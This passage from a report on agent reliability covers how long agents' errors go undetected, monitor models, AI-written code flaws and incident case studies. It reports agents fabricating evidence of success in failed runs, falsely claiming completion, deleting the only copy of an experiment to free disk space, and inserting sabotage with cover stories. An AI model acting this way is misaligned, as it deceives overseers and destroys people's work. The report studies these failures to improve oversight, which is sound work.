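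These timings also come from failed runs alone, so they leave out the errors that agents caught in time. In the same collection, 71% of successful runs contained at least one error that the agent corrected. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers both successful and failed runs, on websites and in desktop programs. Agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors found in 1,259 runs, or about half. The median correction took two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, though the slowest took 78. On tasks where every model made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8%, so the share may keep rising with newer models.

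Agents correct many of their errors within a few steps, so operators will mostly have to deal with the errors that remain when the work is finished, which the agent missed or couldn't fix. Correcting only some errors usually isn't enough to complete a task. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they had corrected all their errors, but only 18% of those on which they had corrected some.

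Work that involves several programs can hide a mistake for longer. For *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents on long office and personal tasks. In one, a user asked for the usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on, and the error became apparent only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished. In the 602 runs where the error became apparent before the end, the median delay was 17 steps.

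In 60% of those 602 runs, the first clear evidence came at the last step. The delay therefore depends partly on how long the run lasts and would probably be longer on longer tasks. Many of the mistakes were also ones that produce no error message, such as choosing records from the wrong year or misreading a quantity and then ordering that amount.

### Noticing a mistake without repairing it

Hu and colleagues also tested whether an agent notices a mistake in work it has inherited. They saved 2,250 states from the failed runs, from 0 to 25 steps after the mistake, and had each agent continue from states saved from its own failed runs. The agent received the task and the history so far, but no warning that anything was wrong.

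Claude Opus 4.8 did best, noticing 44% of the mistakes when it took over five steps after them. None of the other five agents noticed more than a third at any point. Kimi-K3 noticed 8% to 19%, although it could complete 67% of the shorter tasks the researchers used to build the long ones. These rates may be somewhat underestimated, because a model judged whether each agent had noticed by reading its first three passages of reasoning. An agent that became suspicious later, or didn't write its suspicion down, would count as not having noticed.

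Averaged across the six agents, runs in which the agent noticed the mistake succeeded only slightly more often than the rest (15.6% versus 12.2%). Agents often identified a problem but left the wrong data in place or repaired only some of its effects. Timing also matters because the agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. An agent that took control 25 steps after the mistake could see its effects but not how it had happened. GPT 5.5 noticed more mistakes when it took control after 25 steps than after 20, but it completed fewer tasks.

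*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between noticing mistakes and repairing them. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their first mistake but completed only 19% of those tasks. Agents fixing faults in software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still completed 72% of the tasks. The difference seems to come from the software tests, which show a programming agent that something is broken and later confirm the fix. The researchers describe these findings as directional because the samples were smaller than in the rest of the study.

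Most office work has no equivalent of a software test. When an agent merges the records of two customers who share a name, no automated check flags the error. An operator therefore shouldn't count on the agent to notice its own mistakes. If an agent reports that it found and fixed one, someone still has to check that the fix covered everything the mistake affected.

### Runs that end looking normal

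Some agents make their failures harder to detect by fabricating evidence of success, which happened in 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. In most of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to failure rather than the cause. An operator who read only the agent's closing report would not learn that the run had failed, and D would keep growing until someone examined the work itself.

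The final step of a failed run often shows no sign of the mistake, even when the agent fabricates nothing. In 84% of the failed programming and terminal runs in Rahman and colleagues' study, the final step was correct on its own. This doesn't independently confirm what Zhao and colleagues found, because the two studies took many of their terminal runs from the same published collection.

A run can also succeed and still do damage. One agent ran out of disk space while building a software project, so it deleted the largest directory it found. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, but the automatic check still scored the task as solved. Inspecting the finished project would not have revealed the loss. The experiment's owner would have discovered it only when they looked for the files, perhaps long after any backup had expired. Rahman and colleagues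 found only 65 unsafe actions across 2,518 runs, but three quarters of them were irreversible.

### A second model as a monitor

A company could have another AI model watch the agent and raise an alarm. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and asking whether the run had already passed lock-in. They used 300 failed and 300 successful runs, each cut off at several points.

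Given only the task's name, the monitor detected 18.2% of the cases in which the agent was past lock-in. Given the task's main requirements as well, it detected 28.8%. Its alarms were right 82% of the time but came late, with at most 8.7% of failures flagged before lock-in.

The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored an instruction, raising the share of such cases that the monitor caught from 3% to 22%. A monitor has no basis for flagging figures from 2025 if its input doesn't specify that the report should cover 2026. Companies often give an agent a short request and leave the rest to common sense, so a monitor would have little to check the work against.

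Mistakes are somewhat easier to detect once the run is over. Rahman and colleagues gave six models complete runs and asked whether each contained a mistake and, if so, where the first one was. On programming tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32%. Finding the exact step was harder, and the best scores were 27% on programming runs and 32% on terminal runs. Accepting answers up to three steps away raised the best scores to about 50%.

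An operator needs to know where the first mistake happened to choose which snapshot to restore. If the monitor places the mistake too late, the operator may restore a snapshot that already contains the damage, and if it places the mistake too early, the operator loses good work. An alarm that correctly detects a mistake without locating it accurately can therefore shorten D but leave much of the work of R to a person.

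The agents in Zhao and colleagues' runs used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Newer agents probably make fewer of these errors. The remaining errors may not be easier to notice, though, because better models may stop making the obvious ones first.

### Damage that builds up in documents

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured what happens to a document that an agent edits repeatedly, which tests of whole tasks show little about. They used real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and program code.

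Checking thousands of edits by hand would have been impractical, so these researchers at Microsoft used a round-trip test. They gave a model an instruction, then gave it the opposite instruction in a fresh session. One task was to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so any difference is an error. A program compared the content before and after, ignoring changes that didn't affect the meaning, such as writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg. Each document went through ten round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody corrected anything along the way.

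The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content:

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Documents with a large failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

About 80% of all the damage came from large failures, meaning single round trips in which the document lost at least ten percentage points. A typical document survived several round trips almost intact and then lost a lot at once, although the damage looks gradual in the averages. This helps anyone who has kept every version, because the last clean copy may be quite recent. Finding that copy requires comparing versions, because the best models mostly altered content rather than deleting it, so a damaged document can still have the right number of entries.

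Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving at least 98% of the content over 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. An agent that has edited a company's code reliably for months may therefore be less reliable with the company's accounts.

Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the study's test as a deliberate stress test and notes that commercial products add checks and specialised tools. It puts the loss at roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, a range that appears to include a few models below the top three, and at under 1% on average for Python.

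The clarification is reasonable, because few people ask for accounts to be split and merged ten times in a row, and the test counts errors in the reversing edit as well as in the original one. But GPT 5.4 did worse with simple tools. When Laban and colleagues let it read and write files and run code, it preserved 68.3% of the content, compared with 71.5% without these tools. It also preserved less of longer documents, keeping about 91% of the content at 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and 60% at 10,000 tokens.

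Scores on this test have been rising fast. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. The 25% loss was measured on the best models of early 2026, so current ones may well lose less.

The experiment gives no value for D because nobody in it was looking for errors, but it gives an idea of how much damage can build up when D is long. Someone who compared GPT 5.4's document with the original after two edits would find about 6% of the content lost or altered, and someone who waited until the twentieth edit would find almost 29%.

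### Failures that lasted for days or weeks

Wu recorded how long each of 22 incidents lasted and who found it. Detection took far longer than repair. The incidents occurred in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one computer, such as collecting news and writing a daily digest, and sent the results to its owner by chat message.

A person reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the failures. For example, the owner wondered why a digest seemed shallow or why one hadn't arrived. The 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks reported no problem during most of the incidents. The study's design partly explains this difference, because a fault that a test caught immediately never became a hidden failure. Even so, reading the output revealed problems that the checks had missed, and the owner now sets aside half an hour a week to do it.

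In four of the incidents, the system turned an internal fault into believable content. One began with a malformed character in text copied from the web:

1. The character cut short a request to a language model, and the server replied with an error message.
2. A logging function wrote that message to the place where the next stage expected to find summaries of the owner's notes.
3. The next stage asked a model to look for connections among the summaries, many of which were now error messages.
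4. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although no such crisis had happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
5. The system sent the analysis to the owner as an ordinary digest.

If the job had crashed, the owner could have asked about the missing digest. But a message arrived as usual, so only someone who doubted its content would have investigated. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". In another case, the model behind a weekly review didn't respond, so a backup routine filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had done its job. For weeks, the result looked fine on a casual reading.

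An agent caused the 13-hour failure itself. After finishing a task, it wrote a note saying so in a file, not knowing that the file controlled part of the messaging system. From then on, the system removed the text of every reply, and the owner received nothing.

The 60-day failure was the broken backup to an external disk. Not all of that time counts toward D, because Wu knew about the problem well before the end and spent several weeks testing and rejecting six explanations. The computer's security settings were blocking both the backup and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

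This evidence comes from one system, whose owner classified the failures and wrote the paper with help from Claude. Many of the causes were ordinary faults in scripts and settings rather than an agent's decisions. Failures that nobody has found yet are missing, as they are from the figures on network intruders. Wu also suggests that this owner may be unusually attentive, in which case other people would take longer to notice the same problems.

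### Delays in steps and delays in days

These studies time different things, so an operator can't put their results on a single scale.

| Study | Timing starts | Timing stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | An error | The agent has corrected it | Median of 2 to 3 steps, for corrected errors |
| Zhao and colleagues | The decisive error | The first visible sign | About 10 steps |
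| Hu and colleagues | The mistake behind the failure | The record makes the error plain | Median of 17 steps |
| Wu | The failure begins | The failure comes to light or, in at least one case, its cause does | 13 hours to 60 days |

The step counts cover the time until damage becomes visible to anyone who looks. D also includes the wait until someone does look:

D = steps until visible × time per step + wait until someone looks

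If each step takes 30 seconds, a delay of 17 steps lasts eight and a half minutes. If the agent makes its mistake at six on Friday evening and an employee first reads the results at nine on Monday morning, D is 63 hours, and the 17 steps account for almost none of it. When recovery depends on a retention period, the wait until someone reads the results is therefore the part to estimate. After 63 hours, the one-day default for Snowflake tables would have run out, while a database with seven days of backups would still have a clean copy. A failure hidden for 60 days would outlast even the 35 days that Amazon allows for its database backups.

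The number of steps matters when the agent itself does something irreversible later in the same run. Suppose an agent picks up last year's price list at step 10 and emails invoices at step 20. W is then ten steps, or five minutes. With a typical delay of 17 steps, the first sign of trouble would appear at step 27, when customers already have their invoices. Keeping backups for longer wouldn't help, and neither would having an employee read the log as soon as the run ends. Moving the emails to the end of the run would leave more time for evidence of the error to appear, but in most of the failures that Hu and colleagues dated, the evidence first appeared at the final step. Someone would have to compare the invoices with the current price list before the agent sent them.

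Some undo windows depend on both the number of steps and the time elapsed. At 30 seconds a step, an agent that saves a Google Drive file at every step would reach the 100-version limit in 50 minutes. The last clean version could be lost by then, even though evidence of the mistake had been in the log for most of that time.

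## Bugs and security flaws in AI-generated code

Programmers usually keep code in Git, which stores every earlier state, so they can undo an agent's change even years later by adding a new commit (a recorded change) that reverts it. However, this only restores the code. By the time someone finds a flaw, other programs may rely on the faulty part, stored data may follow its format, and an attacker may have used the flaw to copy private information. Flaws in code can also stay hidden for longer than most backups last. In well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, security flaws lasted about four years on average before somebody fixed them.

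### One flaw, found after a day or after a year

Suppose a company asks an agent to let customers share invoices with their accountants through a link. The agent builds each link from the invoice number, so anyone with a link can change the number and open another customer's invoice. The tests pass because every link opens the right invoice.

| | Found after one day | Found after one year |
|---|---|---|
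| Links customers have sent | 30 | 40,000 |
| Programs that use the links | The website | The website, a phone app and two accounting programs |
| Access log, kept for 90 days | Complete | Missing for the first 275 days |
| Repair | Revert the change and replace 30 links | Design a new kind of link, change four programs and replace 40,000 links |
| Invoices that strangers have opened | None, according to the log | Unknown |

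After a day, an engineer can revert the change in minutes, but after a year, reverting it would break the phone app and the accounting programs, so the engineer has to write a replacement first. The old links are also in thousands of emails that the company can't edit, so the company must either cut off the accountants who use those links or leave the flaw open while customers switch.

More work solves both of those problems, but not the third. If a stranger has downloaded the invoices, no change to the code will get them back. The company can no longer undo the harm to its customers' privacy once a stranger opens an invoice, which could happen on the first afternoon. Because most of the log is gone, the company may have to treat every invoice as leaked.

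Git's version history can make a leak worse. If an agent commits a password to a public repository, deleting the line leaves the password in earlier versions, so the owner has to change the password.

A flaw can also remain on users' devices after a fix is released. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, a 2021 study of encryption software, counts a vulnerability as exploitable from the release of the faulty version until users install the patch. The company can update its own website at once, but each customer's phone keeps the faulty app until the customer updates it. For code that other people run, R must therefore include the time they take to install the fix.

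### How long flaws last in human-written code

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects had been in the code before they were fixed. The mean was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and the median was 1,078 days. Project means ranged from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to almost nine in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. These figures include the time taken to write the fix, so they are somewhat longer than D.

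The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the pattern that arises when a hidden flaw has the same chance of discovery every day, however old it is. With a mean of 1,501 days,

share found and fixed within t days = 1 − e^(−t / 1,501)

This gives 2% within 35 days and 22% within a year. As with intruders, the figures cover only the flaws that somebody eventually found.

The date of a fix is on record, but somebody has to work out when the flaw began. Alexopoulos and colleagues used "git blame", a command that shows which commit last changed each line. They applied it to the lines that a fix removed and to those around the lines it added, then averaged the dates of the commits it returned, giving more weight to commits that came up more often. If three lines date from 1,000 days before the fix and one from 200 days before, the estimated lifetime is

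(3 × 1,000 + 1 × 200) / 4 = 800 days

On 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced, this method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days, and its errors had a standard deviation of 933 days. An estimate for a single vulnerability is therefore almost useless, but most of the error cancels out in a large group. For the average of 100 vulnerabilities, the margin of error is about 176 days either way.

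Linux kernel developers often add a "Fixes:" tag to a bug fix, naming the commit that introduced the bug. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, gathered 125,183 of these records. The bugs had a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 years, but 13.5% lasted more than five years. One lasted 19 years because triggering it took about 20 minutes of running a particular test in a loop.

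Most of Qu's records concern ordinary bugs, since only 158 have a number from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that 885 kernel vulnerabilities with a known origin lasted 3.6 years on average. Security flaws probably last longer than ordinary bugs because users report bugs that annoy them, while a security flaw may cause no trouble until someone exploits it.

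Qu also reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. The 0% figure is almost certainly an artefact. LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release* shows no "Fixes:" tags in the releases up to early 2011, so a bug that developers introduced and fixed in 2010 could not appear in Qu's data. The 69% figure is too high because it leaves out bugs from 2022 that nobody has found yet. Detection may well have improved, but by less than Qu reports.

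Developers fix many bugs while they are still working on the code. The Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) covers 53 kernel releases and finds that most fixes made before a release come in the first few days of work on it, after which the rate of fixes falls roughly exponentially.

### What happens to AI-written code after merging

An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before merging it into the main version. Several studies from 2026 follow the code from that point, and their findings differ on whether it is worse than human-written code.

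Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added to 182 open-source projects over 13 months. Overall, developers and agents changed or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as people's. The estimated rate was 11% higher for agents' lines, but the data are consistent with anything from 15% lower to 45% higher. Bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate, and after 180 days they had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. An automatic scanner flagged 14% more possible security weaknesses per line in agents' code, and flagged serious ones at a 51% higher rate.

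*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) similarly found that 4.5% of merged pull requests from agents needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 2.6% of those from people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests. Half of the fixes came in the first week, but the study could not include any that came after day 30.

Other results favour the agents slightly. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests were a little less likely than people's to contain a change that later caused a bug, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four stages of development compared. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) checked who had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Three agents had made that last change only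 33% to 56% as often as their shares of all commits would predict. But this measure excludes bugs that agents fixed, and in Xia and Miller's data agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agents' code.

Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unchanged for longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the method of analysis. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. Only three still did after accounting for lines in the same project often changing together. Comparisons within projects found no difference.

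When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they also found no clear difference in the overall rate of change. But the result for corrections depended on how they sorted commits into bug fixes and other changes, so the 49% is less certain than its statistical margin suggests.

These measures also leave out undiscovered bugs. If flaws in agents' code took longer to notice than flaws in human code, agents would look better than they are in a study that lasts a month or a year.

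Review before merging seems to make some difference. In Xia and Miller's data, the rate of later changes to agents' code, relative to human code, was about 6% higher for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project merged without review. Projects that skip reviews may also differ in other ways.

### Issues that remain, and changes that people revert

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) ran code checkers before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits to find the issues each commit introduced. About 89% of these issues concerned style or maintainability, and under 5% concerned security. Of the issues that could be tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code.

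Older issues were not clearly less likely to remain. The share was 21.3% for those less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If people had kept removing issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones should have been left. This suggests that an issue that survives the first weeks tends to stay, although the age groups contain different projects and tools. The time to a fix varied widely among the individual cases:

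| Issue | AI tool | Time until the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Error handler that hid failures | Claude Code | Hours |
| Unused variable | Claude | 1 day |
| Missing constant that caused a crash | GitHub Copilot | More than 3 weeks |
| Undefined variable that caused a crash | Devin | 42 days |
| Web request with no time limit | Devin | Not fixed after more than a year |

A request with no time limit works normally until the other server fails to respond, and then the program may wait forever. Users therefore have little reason to report the missing limit before that happens.

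A manual check found that about 86% of the reported issues were real and that the label "remaining" or "gone" was right about 85% of the time. The results have no human baseline, so they don't show whether 22.7% is unusually high. An issue can also disappear because someone rewrote the code for another reason, without noticing the problem.

Outright reverts are rare. Khosravani and Mockus compared the share of commits that developers later reverted:

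| Agent | Agent's commits | People's commits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

One suggested explanation for OpenHands' worse results is that people often use it in new, experimental projects. Xia and Miller's estimate for reverts was 42% higher for agents' lines than for people's, but the margin of error was so wide that the true figure could be 43% lower. These figures show no consistent difference between agents and people, and they don't show how soon the reverts came. The closest evidence on timing is that half of the first month's fixes arrived within a week.

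### Public vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. It listed 78 from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly number rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

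Vibe Security Radar starts with a vulnerability's fix and uses git blame to find the commit that introduced the flaw. It then checks that commit for signs of an AI tool and uses language models to assess whether the commit caused the vulnerability. Only 24% of the 46,831 security notices it scanned came with a fix, so it could not trace the rest this way.

Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, calls the count a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security notices. Much of its code appears to be AI-written, but most traces of AI authorship are gone, and the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases.

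The count is also low because the code is new. If flaws in AI-written code last as long as those Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, only about a fifth of the flaws introduced in March 2025 would have been found by March 2026. The known cases are those people found quickly, so an estimate of D based on their ages would be much too short.

### How researchers recognise AI-written code

Nobody can reliably tell from the code itself who wrote it, so these researchers look for traces that the tools leave behind.

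| Source | Signs of AI authorship |
|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Names, email addresses and signatures in commits |
| Rahman, Begoug and Shihab | Branch names, bot accounts and co-author lines in pull requests |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Bot accounts, commit messages, author names and settings files |
| Liu and colleagues | Logins, names, email addresses and co-author lines in commits |
| Georgia Tech SSLab | AI tools' signatures in the commit that introduced the flaw |

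Which agents a study covers depends on the signs it uses to identify AI-generated code. Khosravani and Mockus found that bot accounts alone revealed only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits they could identify by combining methods. A search of pull requests missed 79% of the projects that had Claude Code commits, while a search of commits missed nearly every project that used OpenAI's Codex. Studies that disagree about AI-generated code may therefore be covering different tools.

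Unmarked AI code ends up in the human group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Some human code also ends up in the AI group. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab examined 325 pull requests attributed to agents and judged that people had made the substantive changes in 6.2% of them.

### Faster discovery and faster attacks

AI models are getting better at both finding and exploiting flaws in code. If the people responsible for the code use the models to find flaws, detection latency (D) gets shorter. Attackers can use the models too, which shortens the time limit on undoing a mistake (W), because they may exploit a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

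Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 to help secure their software. The model's clearest advance is in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. Across about 15 sets of tests, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range: three to 13 months).

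The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. In May 2026, 21 organisations, including users of Mythos Preview, reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were good at finding flaws, and that the new one mainly raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

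Searching for old flaws can make detection look slower. Qu found a mean lifetime of 2.8 years for kernel bugs fixed in 2025, compared with 2.1 years for the whole history, because the 2025 fixes included a backlog of very old bugs. If AI models clear more of this backlog, the average age of newly fixed flaws may rise even as new flaws are found sooner.

As AI models get better at writing exploits, the time to exploitation should shrink, which is the time between the publication of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw. Users who delay an update are then at greater risk than before the fix came out. Epoch AI expects that wide access to models that write exploits well would force people to install patches much faster. Its evidence on exploits comes from tests, so it doesn't show how many days real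 attackers now need.

The invoice links show how the two trends interact. If an attacker has the same chance of finding and using the flaw each day, the formula used earlier for spreadsheet cells, with days in place of cells, gives the chance of an attack before the company closes the flaw. The daily chances below are invented:

| Daily chance of an attack | Closed after 1 day | After 30 days | After 1 year |
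|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 6% | 52% |
| 0.6% | 0.6% | 17% | 89% |

If better tools triple the daily chance and the company still takes a year to close the flaw, the risk rises from 52% to 89%. If the company uses similar tools to find and close the flaw within 30 days, the risk falls to 17%, even with the tripled daily chance. Outsiders may search widely used open-source programs for flaws, but nobody outside the company can read its private invoice code, so the company has to run the search itself. Attackers don't need the code, because they can find the flaw by changing the number in a link.

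## How much an agent does before a person notices

The faster an agent works, the more damage a repeated mistake does, even if somebody notices it just as soon. In the customer example, the agent made its 10,000 merges in one night and stopped, so the number of wrong records stayed at 50. If the agent instead updated customer records continuously, at 10,000 an hour, a repeated mistake would keep adding wrong records until somebody noticed it.

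### Error rate, speed and delay

If the agent gets a constant share of records wrong, then

wrong records at discovery = error rate × records per hour × D

The total damage also includes whatever other people and systems have built on those records, such as statements and orders.

With one record in 200 wrong, the agent spoils 50 an hour. A reviewer checks 50 random records an hour and recognises 60% of the errors among them, the average in the spreadsheet experiments. Fifty records contain 0.25 errors on average, so the reviewer catches 0.15 an hour. The first catch therefore takes an average of

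1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 hours

by which time about 333 records are wrong. If ten agents do the same work and the company keeps one reviewer, the first catch still takes 6.7 hours, because the reviewer's sample contains the same share of errors. But by then about 3,333 records are wrong.

Putting the two steps together removes the error rate from the calculation:

wrong records at first catch = records handled per hour / (records checked per hour × share of errors recognised)

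A more accurate agent therefore doesn't reduce the number of wrong records at the first catch. If only one record in 2,000 were wrong, the first catch would take 67 hours, and about 333 records would still be wrong by then. The company would get ten times as much good work for the same damage, but 67 hours is longer than some undo windows, including Snowflake's one-day default. To reduce the damage at first catch, the company has to slow the agent down, check more records or get better at recognising errors.

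These are averages. About one time in 20, nobody catches an error for more than 20 hours, and by then more than 1,000 records are wrong. The agent also continues until somebody stops it, so every hour spent deciding whether to stop it adds another 50 wrong records, or 500 with ten agents.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it took 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading system, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US stock market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

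A technician at Knight copied new software to seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that program on. The old program was supposed to stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares for a customer, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted those shares without retesting the program. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

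An internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails mentioning the error, starting at 8:01 that morning, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

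Senior staff noticed something wrong when the market opened, so most of the loss came from the delay in stopping the system. Engineers looked for the cause while it was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

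### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, or about 109,000 a minute. The affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

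D was at most 78 minutes, but withdrawing the update protected only the computers that hadn't received it yet. Those that had crashed needed repairing, which took more than a week. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of computers were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

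CrowdStrike normally released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. It didn't stage the type of update that failed, which it used to respond quickly to new attack techniques. An automatic checker should have rejected the faulty file but had a bug. Afterwards CrowdStrike promised to release these updates in stages too, starting with a small "canary" group.

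If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the computers and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, assuming the 1% were typical. But with every sound update, the other 99% would wait 78 minutes longer for protection against a new attack.

### How long agents work alone, and how many at once

Most stretches of unattended work by programming agents are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes in data from spring 2026. In that time, an agent that processes 10,000 records an hour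 with a 0.5% error rate could get about 78 records wrong.

In some of the longest stretches, the agent was mostly waiting for tests to finish. Jellyfish Research also found that 83% of the longest stretches involved little human supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary ones.

A mistake can go unnoticed after a stretch ends, because the user may give the next instruction without checking the work. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they were still watching.

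Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. However, Claude classified each action on its own, which could miss actions that are irreversible only in combination, such as 100 saves that push the last clean version out of a file's history.

Most people who use agents still don't run several at once. In an April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 69% of respondents used a single agent and that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that 84% of Claude Code users never had more than two sessions active at once in a 30-day period, and 4.7% had four or more. These figures don't count the helper agents that a session can start by itself.

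People who run several agents at once can lose track of them. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the routines of 14 experienced users at Microsoft's research organisation. They typically ran three sessions at once, and one person had handed out small tasks to 20. The users sometimes missed that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer.

Long and colleagues then built a dashboard showing what each agent was doing and tested it with 16 developers. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect the agents. In the formula for wrong records, such a dashboard raises the number of records handled but doesn't clearly raise the share of errors recognised.

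### Reviewers fall behind

Long and colleagues quote measurements in which programming agents write 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second and an average adult reads about 5. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as a person can read, and three agents together write 19 to 26 times as fast.

Reviewers may also recognise far fewer than 60% of errors. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that an agent had put in their code. If the customer company's reviewer recognised only 6% of errors, one agent would produce 3,333 wrong records before the reviewer first caught one, as many as ten agents produce with a reviewer who recognises 60%. Accidental errors are probably easier to spot than sabotage, because some of the sabotage came with a plausible cover story.

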